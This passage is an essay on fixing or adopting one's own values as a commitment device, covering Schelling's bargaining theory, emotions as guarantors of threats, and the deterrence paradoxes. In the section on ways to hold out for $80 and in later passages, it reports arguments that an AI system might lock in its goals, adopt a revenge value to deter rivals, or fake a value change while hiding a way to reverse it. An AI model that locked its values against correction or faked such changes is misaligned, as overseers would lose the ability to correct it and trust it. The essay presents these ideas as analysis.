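# Fixing One's Own Values as a Commitment Device

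## Commitment, bargaining power and what it means to fix one's values

A commitment device is anything that removes or penalises an agent's later options so that others will believe what the agent says it will do. A general who burns the bridges behind his troops uses one, because the enemy can see that he has no way to retreat. Fixing one's own values would be a less familiar commitment device. An agent's values are the things it wants for their own sake, and it uses them to rank outcomes. Economists write them as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. Fixing them means making them unable to change later. A person, state or AI system that had visibly done this might get better terms from a rival than one whose values could still change.

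The reasoning goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote on bargaining and nuclear strategy during the Cold War. Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short 1993 memoir, that he thought of the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of an early book on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. He had not read the book itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he often saw people use the idea.

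### Why a bargain has no resting place

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, studies the part of bargaining where more for one side means less for the other, and leaves aside the search for gains both can share. Suppose the lowest price a seller would accept is below the highest price a buyer would pay. Any price in between is better for both than no sale. Suppose also that each knows the other's limit. If the seller asks for a price near the top, the buyer holds out, because he knows the seller would take less rather than lose the sale. The seller can respond to a low offer for the same reason. At any price between their limits, at least one of them would have accepted a worse price rather than lose the sale, and the other knows it.

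One bargainer eventually concedes because he thinks the other will not, and the other stands firm because he expects the concession. Each expectation depends on the other, so the two sides' wants do not by themselves determine the price. Schelling looked for the answer in tactics and singled out "some voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice".

Qualities that people usually consider weaknesses can therefore help in bargaining. Schelling remarks that a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. Union leaders who want $2 an hour, and expect management to counter with $1.60, may stir up their members until the leaders could not accept less than $2 even if they wished to. The leaders have given up some of their authority, so management now faces a strike that they cannot call off.

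### The house and the side bet

In Schelling's main example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. If he values the house because it is near his business, he could make this true by moving the business. But he would then be paying $16,000 for a house worth only $16,000 to him, which leaves him no better off than if he had kept the business where it was and paid $20,000.

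So he instead makes an enforceable bet with a third party, which he cannot withdraw from, that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Before the bet, a price of $18,000 would have left him $2,000 ahead, and he would have paid it if pressed. After the bet, the same price would cost him $23,000, which is $3,000 more than the house is worth to him, so he would walk away. Even $16,001 would be too much. At $16,000 he forfeits nothing and comes out $4,000 ahead. The seller can accept that price or keep the house, and he will sell unless he is angry enough to refuse out of spite.

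On these figures, the forfeit has to be at least $4,000. With a forfeit of $3,000, the buyer would still pay up to $17,000, and the seller could work that out. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) uses a game to show why the size of a penalty matters in general. One player needs a penalty of at least 3 to make a threat believable, and the other needs at least 4. If the only available penalty lies between those figures, only the first player can make a believable threat, and the second loses because the penalty is too small to commit him.

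The bet also has a weakness, as Schelling himself points out. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel it. If the third party refuses, the seller can sell at $16,000, and the third party collects nothing. Any penalty owed to another person can be waived by that person. The buyer could bet with so many people that bringing them all into the negotiation would be too expensive, but if every interested party can join, the price is as open as it was before.

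A commitment therefore has to be irrevocable, or nearly so. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences wrote in *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), its paper on the two men's economics prize, that commitments that are easy to reverse "will not elicit large concessions". A commitment also has to be visible, because a buyer who makes the bet but cannot prove it gives up his flexibility and gains nothing in return.

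The other side must also understand the terms, and the terms must leave little room for argument. A negotiator can hold to a principle such as profit sharing more easily than to a wage demand of $2.07½, because nobody can say why the wage should not be $2.02¼. If the terms are vague, the opponent can try to show that a concession would not break the commitment. The commitment must come before the other side makes its own. If the seller has already bound himself to $19,000, the buyer's bet only guarantees an impasse, because their demands are incompatible.

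Few commitment devices meet every requirement. Schelling thought it remarkable that neither people nor nations have any simple, universal way to commit themselves. Most available ways are ambiguous or uncertain, or work only occasionally, so who can commit, and how, depends largely on laws and institutions. A commitment made by changing what one wants would not depend on a court or a board of directors, provided others could see the change.

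### Threats and promises

The buyer's bet fixes his own course of action whatever the seller does, while a threat fixes how someone will react to what the other side does. Someone who makes a threat declares that if the other side misbehaves, he will do something he would plainly rather not do when the moment arrives. Telling a trespasser that one will shoot him is a threat in this sense. Telling him that one will call the police is not, because one would want to call them anyway; Schelling suggests the word "warning" for such cases.

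A threat is credible only if others have reason to expect that the threatener will carry it out. Its purpose is to deter, so once the other side has gone ahead, carrying out the threat would only leave the threatener worse off. The other side can work this out in advance, and so ignores the threat.

Promises fail for the same reason, but with the order of events reversed. A kidnapper who has lost his nerve would like to let his prisoner go, and the prisoner would gladly promise not to inform on him. Once free, though, the prisoner has no reason to keep quiet. Both want the promise to be binding, but neither can make it so. For the same reason, Schelling counts the "right to be sued" among the useful privileges of a corporation, since nobody would lend to a firm that creditors could not take to court.

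Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives a version with numbers. Two players each choose to be friendly or aggressive. If both are friendly they get 30 each, and if both are aggressive they get 20 each. If only one is aggressive, that player gets 50 and the other gets 0. They play twice. Before the first round, player 1 promises to be friendly in the second round if player 2 is friendly in the first. If player 2 believed this, she would be friendly in the first round, since player 1's friendliness in the second is worth 30 to her and she gives up at most 20. But the second round is the last, and player 1 gains 20 in it by being aggressive, whatever player 2 does. She knows he will break his promise, so both players are aggressive in both rounds and get 20 each time.

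With the same figures, if player 1's dislike of breaking his promise outweighed a gain of 20, keeping it would be the better choice even in the last round.

Threats and promises also depend on each other. Myerson (2018) argues in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence* that a threat deters only when it comes with a believable promise of better treatment for better behaviour. A threat has no effect on people who expect punishment whatever they do, so an agent that always sought revenge would deter nobody.

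Game theorists built a check for credibility into their methods. In 1965 Reinhard Selten, whom Schelling's work influenced, proposed a test for predictions about games that is now called subgame perfection. It requires each player's plan to still be the best one for him from every point the game could reach. The test rules out many predictions that rest on empty threats. But it takes the players' preferences as given, and a threat that isn't credible under one set of preferences may be credible under another.

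Schelling saw this and mentioned it in passing. A threatener could pretend to a desire for revenge so strong that it outweighed the damage to himself, but Schelling thought this option "most readily available to the truly revengeful". For someone who really wants revenge the problem does not come up. When the time comes he would like to carry out the threat. (The economists Robert Frank and Jack Hirshleifer later built accounts of the emotions on this thought.)

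### Three ways to hold out for $80

The word "commitment" covers several different things, and a simple bargaining example from *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) helps to separate them. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, and the orthogonality thesis says that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.) Two agents, here called Ann and Ben, must divide $100, and both get nothing if they cannot agree. Suppose at first that they care only about money. Ann would like $80, but Ben knows that she would take $50, or $20, rather than nothing.

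Ann could **bind an action**. She deposits $81 with a lawyer, who must give it to a charity if she signs for less than $80. Signing for $79 would now leave her $2 worse off than walking away. The deposit does not change what she wants. She still prefers $50 to nothing, and would accept it if Ben got the lawyer and the charity to release her.

Or she could **adopt a value**, which means giving herself a want she did not have. In Miller and colleagues' version one agent comes to suffer enormous disutility from any share under eighty percent, and the other will then probably give it at least $80. If Ann's utility used to equal her dollars, it now equals her dollars minus 81 whenever her share is below $80. The subtraction is the same as with the deposit, and if Ben can see it he has the same reason to give way. What differs is where the penalty sits. Nobody else holds it, so nobody else can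 waive it, and Ann does not refuse $50 through gritted teeth. Refusing is what she now prefers. (If Ben has done the same to himself, they both go home with nothing.)

In *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, the anthropologist Daniel Fessler and the philosopher Katinka Quintelier draw nearly the same distinction. They call a commitment objective when the agent has arranged external penalties for changing course or has removed the other courses altogether. They call it subjective when the agent values the chosen act more highly in itself, so that the only penalty for giving it up is internal, such as shame. They also hold that objective commitments are more reliable signals. If they are right, Ann's deposit has an advantage over her new want, because Ben can check a contract more easily than he can check what Ann wants.

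Miller and colleagues argue that a rational agent should adopt a new value only if it expects to do better by its old ones. For this to happen, the agent will usually have to care how others will treat it, and others will have to be able to observe its values at least in part. An agent far stronger than everyone around it would have no such reason to change its values. They take the idea from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who suggested in 2008 that an AI system might deter attacks by changing its utility function to value revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and then revealing the change. Jon Elster, a theorist of rationality, had already described a human counterpart in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), where he observes that people may bind themselves against anger, but may also bind themselves *to* anger to get their way.

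Ann's remaining option is to **fix the values she already has**. If she cares only about money, this doesn't help her in the division of the $100, because Ben already knew that she would always prefer $20 to nothing. Fixing her values helps if those values would already lead her to reject a low offer. Suppose Ann did four-fifths of the work that earned the money, and sincerely thinks it better to take nothing than to accept less than $80. Ben may still hold out, hoping that she will tire or that a friend will persuade her to accept less. Once her view can no longer change, and Ben knows it, he has no reason to hold out.

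An agent can have a reason to fix its values even when it has no rivals. Miller and colleagues explain this with the stock example of an AI system that wants only to make paperclips. If it considers switching to thumbtacks, it can judge the switch only by the number of paperclips that would result, so it will probably keep its current goal. Writers on AI call this goal integrity. It gives an agent a reason to fix its current values rather than adopt new ones, except where the new ones would change how others behave.

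An agent can also both adopt a new value and fix it, and may have to do both for the change to work strategically. Miller and colleagues note that an agent would serve its old values even better if it could fake the change, or hide a mechanism that later reversed it. Others will suspect this and trust the new value less. The power to change one's values also weakens an older reason to keep promises, the fear of losing one's reputation. An agent has less to lose by breaking its word if it can then visibly remake itself as trustworthy. If an agent is fully free to rewrite its values, others may therefore not rely on any of them until it gives up some of that freedom.

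### What strong self-modification would add

At present, people mostly cannot do this. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, lists the ways people can now alter their own preferences. They can change their friends or what they read and watch, meditate, or take drugs. The results are limited and not always predictable, and beliefs are harder to change than preferences. Ann might spend a year among people who despise compromise and become only slightly more stubborn, or become stubborn about the wrong things.

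Strong self-modification is the ability to choose one's own beliefs and preferences precisely and lastingly. MacAskill thinks people will probably have it one day. The clearest case is a digital mind, whose preferences lie in code or in the numerical weights of a neural network, where someone who understood them well enough could edit them. Biological people might eventually be able to do the same by changing their brains. In bargaining, Ann could use this ability to add the one term about shares under $80 and leave her other wants alone. She could also make the new want last by adding a wish to keep it. Ben might still be unable to check that she had made these changes.

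MacAskill is concerned that powerful people might use the ability to fix their values to settle the long-run future, and his examples hardly involve bargaining. He imagines a religious zealot who makes his faith immune to evidence, and a political extremist who makes his party loyalty irrevocable to show how deep it goes. He also expects ordinary people to face social pressure to adopt an unshakeable abhorrence of views their community condemns. The zealot acts from conviction, while the extremist and those who conform to social pressure are already trying to show their commitment to others, though these others are allies.

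There is some reason to doubt that people with power would bind themselves to gain an advantage. Elster once treated constitutions as a way for societies to bind themselves, but he later came to mostly agree with his friend, the historian Jens Arup Seip, that in politics people only try to bind others. Schelling's buyer, however, binds himself in order to constrain someone else, so the same act can have both aims.

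How far the practice would spread depends on why people fix their values. If they do so only out of conviction, those who are unsure or want to keep learning will leave theirs open. If fixing one's values wins better terms in bargaining, the unsure will also come under pressure to do it, as will any firm or state whose power rests on advanced AI and whose rivals have the same technology. Would such rivals fix their values to gain a bargaining advantage, or only because they believe in them?

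## How emotions can make threats and promises believable

People mostly cannot decide what to want, but some already want things that make their threats and promises credible. A person who cannot bear being cheated may spend more on getting even than he lost. Another would feel so bad about breaking a promise that he keeps it even when nobody could hold him to it. In the 1980s several economists argued that such feelings often benefit the person who has them, because of how other people treat him.

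In *Страсти в нашем разуме*, the Russian edition of his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*, the economist Robert Frank (2024) uses the theft of a briefcase to explain the idea. Smith wants Jones's $200 leather briefcase. If Smith steals it, Jones can press charges. He would get the briefcase back and Smith would spend 60 days in jail, but the day in court would cost Jones $300 in lost earnings, leaving him $100 worse off than if he had let the matter drop. Frank supposes that Jones is about to move to a distant city, so he would gain nothing by scaring off other thieves. If Smith knows that Jones cares only about his material interests, he can take the briefcase safely.

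Now suppose the theft would make Jones so angry that he would give up a day's earnings, or even a week's, to see Smith punished. On these figures, seeing Smith punished has to be worth more than $100 to Jones. If Smith knows how angry Jones would be, he leaves the briefcase alone, and Jones keeps it without going to court. Jones's anger has the same effect as the forfeit in Schelling's side bet on the house, but other people do not control it, just as they do not control Ann's new want.

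Frank applies the same reasoning to bargains and promises. Someone known to hate unfair deals can walk away from one even when it would profit him, and others will offer him better terms because they expect him to. Schelling had suggested that a kidnapper's prisoner could make a promise of silence believable by confessing to a crime, which the kidnapper could then use to blackmail him. A strong enough conscience would also make the promise believable, if the kidnapper could tell that the prisoner had one.

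Frank acknowledges that such feelings can do harm. He opens his first chapter with the Hatfields and the McCoys, two Appalachian families who killed each other's members for more than 35 years, each attack avenging the last. Either family could have ended the feud at any time by not avenging the latest attack. A taste for revenge is useful only when it prevents an attack. Frank claims that the passions serve people's interests well in general, which is consistent with their leading to disaster in many cases.

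### Who has the last word

Jack Hirshleifer, an economist who studied conflict, describes an interaction between two people in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (written in 1984, published in 1987). The first person to move cares only about his own income. The other person moves second, and last. The first mover chooses what to do based on how he expects the second to feel about it.

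Suppose Ann and Ben, from the earlier example, share a business, and Ben must choose between two ways of running it. The first earns him $30 and Ann $50. The second earns him $20 and Ann $100. After he chooses, Ann can give Ben some of her money or spend some of it on hurting him. If she cares only about money, she will do neither. Ben expects this, so he chooses the first way, although the second would earn them $40 more in total. Ann would promise him a share of the extra money, but once he had chosen the second way, she would have no reason to pay.

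Suppose instead that Ann cares about Ben so much that she always evens out their incomes. The first way now leaves each of them with $40 and the second leaves each with $60, so Ben, who is still selfish, chooses the second. Ann ends up with $60, $10 more than if she were selfish too. Hirshleifer was building on Gary Becker's 1974 argument that a selfish child will act for the good of the whole family if a loving parent shares out the income.

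Gratitude would cost Ann less. If she isn't fond of Ben but repays a good turn with $30, he gets $50 from the second way and $30 from the first, so he chooses the second and she keeps $70. Anger would cost her the least. If the first way would make her angry enough to spend $10 to destroy $15 of Ben's income, he can expect $15 from it and $20 from the second, so he chooses the second and Ann keeps $100. But if Ben misjudges her and chooses the first, she ends up with $40, which is less than if she had stayed calm.

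Hirshleifer (1993), in *The Affections and the Passions*, calls the two kinds of feeling affections and passions. Affections are stable goodwill or ill will towards a particular person, whatever that person does. Passions, such as gratitude and anger, are responses to how someone has acted. Either kind can make a selfish person cooperate, within limits. Affections are less precise. A benevolent Ann pays Ben whatever he chooses, and her love makes it harder for her to threaten him. If Ann simply hated Ben, she would want to hurt him whatever he chose, so her hatred would give him no reason to choose well.

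The effect of benevolence also depends on who holds the money. If the first way brought Ben $70 and Ann $10, she would have nothing to share with him and could not take any of his money. He would choose the first way, because the second would leave him with only $60.

The order of moves matters just as much. If Ann gave Ben his share before he chose, he could keep it and still choose the first way. Hirshleifer's example is King Lear, who gives his kingdom to two of his daughters and then has to rely on their gratitude. Lear is generous, but he has given up the last move, and his daughters turn him out.

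Hirshleifer adds a condition for any account that relies on evolution. To survive in competition with selfish people, an emotional person must come out ahead materially, not just feel good about helping someone. If the second way of running the business brought Ben $20 and Ann only $70, Ben would still cooperate with a benevolent Ann, since he would end up with $45 instead of $40. But she would also end up with $45, which is $5 less than a selfish Ann would get from the first way.

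In *The Dark Side of the Force*, a collection of his papers on conflict, Hirshleifer remarks that "unselfishness certainly exists, but don't bet on it". His argument needs little unselfishness, because the first mover can be entirely selfish.

### Honest and dishonest people

Smith and Ben both know how the other person will react, but in real life they would have to find out. Frank writes that Schelling, Hirshleifer and others had noticed that irrational dispositions could be useful, but that none of them had worked on whether, or how, other people could recognise one. He took up the problem in a paper about honesty, *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987). He notes that a blush can give away a lie, which is embarrassing at the time, but that a person gains from a reputation as a blusher where people need to trust each other.

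Everyone in Frank's model is either honest or dishonest by nature. People meet in pairs, deal once and never meet again, so nobody can punish a cheat afterwards. 鵜野 (2021) works through the model with numbers in *道徳的情操は経済的選好の限界を越えられるか*, a Japanese-language review of it. In a venture that requires trust, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Partner is honest | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest person gets** | 3 | 1 |
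| **Cheat gets** | 4 | 2 |

A pair can also choose a more limited venture in which each can watch the other. Each then gets 2, whether or not they are honest. A dishonest person loses nothing by trying for the venture that needs trust, because he would get at least 2 there as well, but an honest person could end up with 1.

People's faces, voices and manner give signs of what they are like. Frank treats these signs as a score with two parts, one set by the person's nature and the other by chance. In his worked example, honest people score 3 on average and dishonest people score 2, and chance can raise or lower anyone's score by up to 2. Dishonest people therefore score between 0 and 4, and honest people between 1 and 5. Only an honest person can score above 4 and only a dishonest person can score below 1, but a score between 1 and 4 could belong to either.

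To judge a score in the middle, an honest person also has to consider how common honesty is. If *h* is the share of honest people in the population, and *f*<sub>H</sub> and *f*<sub>D</sub> are how often honest and dishonest people get the score *S*, then

Pr(honest | *S*) = *h f*<sub>H</sub>(*S*) / [*h f*<sub>H</sub>(*S*) + (1 − *h*) *f*<sub>D</sub>(*S*)].

Someone who scores 3 has a 44 per cent chance of being honest if 30 per cent of people are honest, and an 81 per cent chance if 70 per cent are. With these payoffs, an honest person should risk the venture that needs trust if the chance that his partner is honest is at least one half, because the possible payoffs of 3 and 1 then average at least the 2 he could get safely. The minimum score he should require therefore falls as the share of honest people rises, from 3 when about 35 per cent are honest to 2 when about 65 per cent are.

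Everybody wants a partner with a high score, so the highest scorers pair off with each other, then the next highest, and so on. This makes a high score valuable to anyone who has it, including a cheat.

If the signs were perfect, honest people would find each other and earn 3, while cheats would have to deal with other cheats and earn 2, so honesty would take over. If the signs carried no information, a cheat would earn 1 more than an honest person would with the same partner, and honesty would die out. Frank studies the cases in between.

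When almost nobody is honest, honest people trust only those who score above 4, and about 14 per cent of honest people do. They pair off and earn 3 each, while everyone else earns 2. Honest people therefore average about 2.14, so their numbers grow. When almost everybody is honest, people trust anyone who scores above 1, and about 86 per cent of dishonest people do. They earn 4 each, which brings the dishonest average to about 3.7, compared with 3 for the honest, so the number of dishonest people grows. Neither group can drive out the other, and on these figures their average earnings are equal when slightly more than half the population is honest.

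So far reading the signs has taken no effort, but Frank also considers what happens when it does. Suppose, for simplicity, that anyone can learn a partner's nature for certain by giving up half a unit. An honest person who checks and deals with another honest person gets 2.5. One who trusts blindly gets an average of 3*h* + 1(1 − *h*), which is also 2.5 when 75 per cent of people are honest. If the share is higher, checking isn't worth the effort, so cheats go undetected and multiply. If it is lower, honest people check, and cheats earn only 2. The population therefore settles into a mix again, with 75 per cent honest.

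Frank's result depends on people being able to choose their partners, and rivals often cannot. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, a later paper which builds on Frank, argues that choice isn't essential, because being committed can also change how existing partners behave. The briefcase supports this. Jones didn't pick Smith, and he only needs Smith to believe in his temper. (The paper also remarks that Frank's work has had a surprisingly modest role in the scientific debate about where morality comes from.)

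### Hard to fake and hard to switch off

If cheats could copy the signs of honesty perfectly and effortlessly, the signs would soon mean nothing. Frank compares these signs to the monarch butterfly's wing pattern, which warns birds that the butterfly is poisonous. The viceroy butterfly has a similar pattern without the poison. The two species can coexist for a long time because the copy is imperfect and because looking closely takes a bird more effort than it is worth.

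The psychologist Steven Pinker (1997), in *How the Mind Works*, compares a passion to the Doomsday Machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, a network of buried nuclear bombs that goes off automatically if anyone attacks the Soviet Union or tries to disarm the bombs. The machine would deter an attack because nobody can stop it from retaliating, but in the film it deters nobody because the Soviets have not yet announced it. On this view, rage can deter others only if the angry person can't control it and others can see it.

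But a person could fake rage to frighten off his enemies and, if that failed, skip any revenge that would hurt him too. Pinker guesses that evolution tied the emotions to parts of the body that people cannot control at will. People flush, tremble, sweat and go pale, and someone watching can take these as evidence that the feeling is real. Pinker doesn't know why people didn't evolve the ability to fake these signs, since a faker would do very well if everyone else's expressions were honest, and he calls the theory unproven. Frank's model gives part of an answer, because in it some fakers can survive without making the signs useless. Experiments are needed to find out how well people actually read one another's characters.

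A feeling also has to be hard to switch off. If Jones could calm himself down by thinking about the $300, Smith could count on him to do it. Pinker borrows a gentler example from Frank. Someone who chooses a spouse for sensible reasons, such as looks and income, will have equally sensible reasons to leave when a better prospect appears. Landlords and tenants deal with the same problem by signing a lease that is expensive to break. Couples needed some way to reassure each other long before there were marriage laws. Love can reassure a partner because the person in love never decided to feel it, and so cannot simply decide to stop.

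Real anger is probably less automatic than a Doomsday Machine. Zizzo (2003), in *Anger, Rationality and Neuroeconomics*, argues from psychological and brain research that anger involves a good deal of thought and depends on many things, including what the angry person thinks the other intended. If so, Smith might escape Jones's anger by persuading Jones that he took the briefcase by mistake.

Nobody in these accounts becomes angry as part of a plan to deter people. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, a review of the theory and of experiments on facial expressions, explain that natural selection shaped emotions and that people often don't know what their emotions are for. For example, people felt disgust at rotting flesh long before anyone knew about microbes. Frank leaves room for upbringing as well, since what people believe about human nature affects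 what they teach their children. He asks in the title of his 1987 paper what *Homo economicus* would want if he could choose his own utility function, but nobody in the model can choose one. Elster (1998), in *Emotions and economic theory*, asks whether people can choose to have an emotion because it would be useful to them.

Frank's theory has limited implications for an agent that fixes its values on purpose. If Frank is right, certain dispositions benefit, on average, those who happen to have them, in the conditions that shaped human beings. It doesn't follow that someone who calculated the advantage could acquire the disposition, or that others would trust it if he did, since people believe in an angry man's anger partly because he didn't choose it.

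### Ross and Dumouchel's objection

In 2004 the philosophers Don Ross and Paul Dumouchel criticised Frank's account in the journal *Rationality and Society*. They argued that it misused game theory, because a utility function should include everything that a player cares about, including anger and guilt as well as money. If Jones would prefer to lose $100 and see Smith in jail, then suing is his best move, and he never had the problem that Frank says his anger solves. Similarly, two people who would both hate to cheat do not face the payoffs in Frank's table. In their view, emotional signals help people to settle what their preferences are, and so which game they are playing, rather than binding a player within a game.

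Frank replied in the same journal with *In Defense of Sincerity Detection*. He meant material payoffs, and he wanted to know whether people who give up material gains to be honest can still prosper materially. They can if they recognise sincere partners before dealing with them, and Frank maintained that people do this well enough.

Ross and Dumouchel are right about the terms. Frank does describe emotional people as acting irrationally, and he says that by "rational" he means self-interested, which is not how game theorists use the word. But Smith leaves the briefcase alone because of what Jones would do, whether one calls that a solved problem or a different game. Their point also clarifies what kind of commitment an emotion is. Jones is like Ann after she has come to hate any share under $80, rather than Ann when she leaves a deposit with a lawyer and still wants only money.

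Frank argues that calculating, selfish people would regularly do worse than emotional ones. To a reviewer in The New York Review of Books, this seemed to lead to a paradox. How can people do better for themselves by not trying to? The paradox goes away if we distinguish between satisfying all of one's desires and having more money. Jones acts on everything he wants, including revenge. Frank then counts only Jones's money, and finds that Jones would have had less of it if money were all he wanted.

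### Anger that depends on what people expect

More recent work puts the emotion into the utility function from the start. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, study a two-player game over $20. The first player can share, which gives her $7 and the second player $13, or she can grab. If she grabs, the second player can accept, which gives her $17 and him $3, or punish her, which leaves both with nothing. A second player who cares only about money will accept the $3, so the usual prediction is that the first player grabs.

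In their model a player becomes frustrated when the most he can now get is less than he had expected. The difference between the two, in dollars, is his frustration *F*. His utility is

own money − *θ* × *F* × the other player's money,

where *θ* measures how much frustration makes him want to hurt her. Suppose that the second player expected her to share. He expected $13 and can now get at most $3, so *F* is 10. Accepting is worth 3 − *θ* × 10 × 17 to him, and punishing is worth 0. He will punish her if *θ* is greater than 3/170, or about 0.018. But if he had expected her to grab all along, *F* is zero and he accepts the $3, however hot-tempered he is.

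The game therefore has two stable outcomes if the second player has enough temper. In one, the first player shares because she expects him to punish her if she grabs. In the other, she grabs and he tolerates it because he expected it. A threat can move the players from the second outcome to the first. If he tells her that he will punish a grab, and thinks she believes him, he expects her to share. A grab would then surprise him and make him angry enough to carry out the threat. Making the threat changes what he would want to do, although his *θ* stays the same. This result isn't guaranteed, because the players could ignore the threat and stay at the old outcome.

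Dufwenberg and colleagues tested the model on 294 people, who played 20 rounds against changing opponents. In half the sessions, the second player could send a message. First players shared 41 per cent of the time without messages and 58 per cent with them. More than half the messages contained threats. In the basic version of the game, first players shared 66 per cent of the time after a threat and 46 per cent after any other message. When first players grabbed, second players who had made a threat punished them 43 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who had sent another message.

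So threats worked, although the second players who made them usually didn't punish a player who grabbed anyway. Second players chose whether to threaten, and those with worse tempers may have done so more often. That could explain some of the difference in punishment, but the difference remained when Dufwenberg and colleagues controlled for variation between individuals. Stated beliefs also changed as the model predicts. After sending a threat, second players expected more sharing and said they were more likely to punish a grab.

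First players shared far less often when punishing cost the second player more. In the sessions with messages, they shared 85 per cent of the time in the basic game when it cost $1, but 25 per cent of the time when it cost $5. Apparently, most of them did not expect anyone to be angry enough to pay $5 to punish.

If anger depends on expectations, as it does in this model, it protects only what a person expects to keep, a weakness that Jones's temper did not have in Frank's example. A rival who takes a little at a time, and waits for each loss to become normal before taking more, will provoke less anger than one who takes everything at once.

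## Whether it is rational to adopt a value for its effects on others

Unlike Jones, who did not choose his temper, an agent that can choose what it wants faces the question of whether its choice is rational. Suppose it adopts a desire for revenge so that others will leave it alone, and someone attacks it anyway. Revenge would now help nobody. In the 1970s and 1980s, philosophers debated whether taking revenge would still be rational, usually with nuclear weapons as the example. Their answers also bear on whether an agent that adopts a value for strategic reasons has to make the change irreversible.

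### An intention that a good person cannot form

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. A bluff would probably fail because spies or leaks would expose it, so the nation must actually intend to retaliate. But retaliation would kill millions of innocent people, hold back the world's recovery and perhaps produce enough fallout to end the human race. The nation knows that, if attacked, it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

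In a hypothetical case, an attack would do 100 units of harm, and retaliation would add 50 more and prevent nothing. If the rival expects no retaliation, the chance of an attack is 20 per cent, so the expected harm is 20. If the rival is certain of retaliation, the chance falls to 1 per cent, and the expected harm is 1 per cent of 150, or 1.5. Intending to retaliate therefore greatly reduces the expected harm, although retaliating would only add to the harm done.

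Kavka concludes that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. Most moral philosophers had assumed that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. Kavka thinks this is true of ordinary intentions, which matter mainly because of the acts they lead to. But an intention to retaliate can also deter a rival, in which case the retaliation never happens. Someone can want to have this intention without wanting to carry it out.

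A national leader who is rational and morally good may be unable to form the intention to retaliate, even if she sees that she ought to form it, whereas a vengeful leader would have no such difficulty. The good leader can pledge to retaliate, but Kavka counts this only as trying to form the intention. To be good, she must accept the moral reasons against retaliation as conclusive, and if she accepts them and is still ready to retaliate, she is not rational.

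The good leader would have to become more like the vengeful one, and care more about retribution than about innocent lives. She can't do this just by deciding to, so she would have to start some process, such as re-education, and hope that it changed her values. Kavka compares her to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a good college hoping to pick up his classmates' habits. Strategists had already suggested handing control of the weapons to a machine, or to someone known to want revenge. Kavka's leader would in effect hand control to her future self. Kavka thinks it could be right for her to corrupt herself like this.

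One could object that good people find it hard to corrupt themselves, so the leader would do better to bluff. Kavka replies that she can bluff and also try to corrupt herself, and that when the stakes are high enough, even a small chance of success is worth having. He also considers a leader who is already vengeful, and argues that it could be wrong for her to reform. She would have a strategic reason to keep her values, just as the good leader has one to adopt new values.

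Kavka expects few real cases to meet all his conditions, since bluffing will usually be promising. Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, goes further, saying the paradox has nothing to do with nuclear deterrence as the United States actually practised it. A nation might deter an attack by making retaliation automatic, or by leaving its rival unsure what would happen. Lewis still agrees with Kavka about what would follow if a case did meet the conditions.

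### Gauthier's case for carrying out the intention

David Gauthier, who tried to show that self-interested people have reason to be moral, thought Kavka and Lewis were wrong to separate the question of whether it is rational to form an intention from whether it is rational to act on it. In a 1984 article he argued that if forming an intention is rational, so is acting on it, unless something has happened that the agent did not allow for. A sensible agent allows for the possibility that a threat will fail, so on this view, if making the threat was rational, carrying it out is too. Dworkin similarly held in *Nuclear Intentions* (1985) that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification.

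This is easier to accept for promises than for threats. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, describes a farmer whose crops ripen a week before his neighbour's. Each would do better if they harvested both farms together. But the farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so once the neighbour has helped him, he gains nothing by helping in return. If the farmer always does whatever is best for him from that moment on, he can't sincerely promise to help. His neighbour is a good judge of sincerity, so the farmer harvests alone.

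Gauthier thinks that a farmer who accepts help with his harvest and then doesn't return it is reasoning badly. He judges a way of making decisions by how well someone's life goes when he uses it, including the offers other people make because he uses it. A farmer who keeps his word gets help with his harvest and is better off even after he has returned the help. So Gauthier holds that returning it is rational, although by then the farmer gains nothing from doing so.

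He applies the same reasoning to a puzzle of Kavka's. Suppose a rich scholar will pay Ann a million dollars at midnight if he believes she intends to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The scholar is hard to fool, but he will not take the money back if she changes her mind. Kavka thinks it would be irrational for her to drink the toxin in the morning, since she would already have the money. If she expects to be rational, it is hard to see how she could intend to drink it.

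Gauthier disagrees. He points out that Ann would gladly spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in her mouth and a timer set to release the toxin at eight, if the scholar would accept that as proof. Deciding to drink the toxin would get her the same money without the uncomfortable night. If Gauthier is right, a firm enough resolution can replace a commitment device.

### Parfit's and Lewis's reply

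Lewis argues that forming an intention and carrying it out are separate acts done at different times, so one can be right and the other wrong. He therefore sees no inconsistency in approving of the leader's decision to become vengeful while condemning the retaliation it might lead to.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued for the same conclusion with a story called "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery", first published in 1984. A robber threatens to kill a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. If the man obeys, the robber may kill the whole family anyway to avoid being identified. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has nothing to gain by staying.

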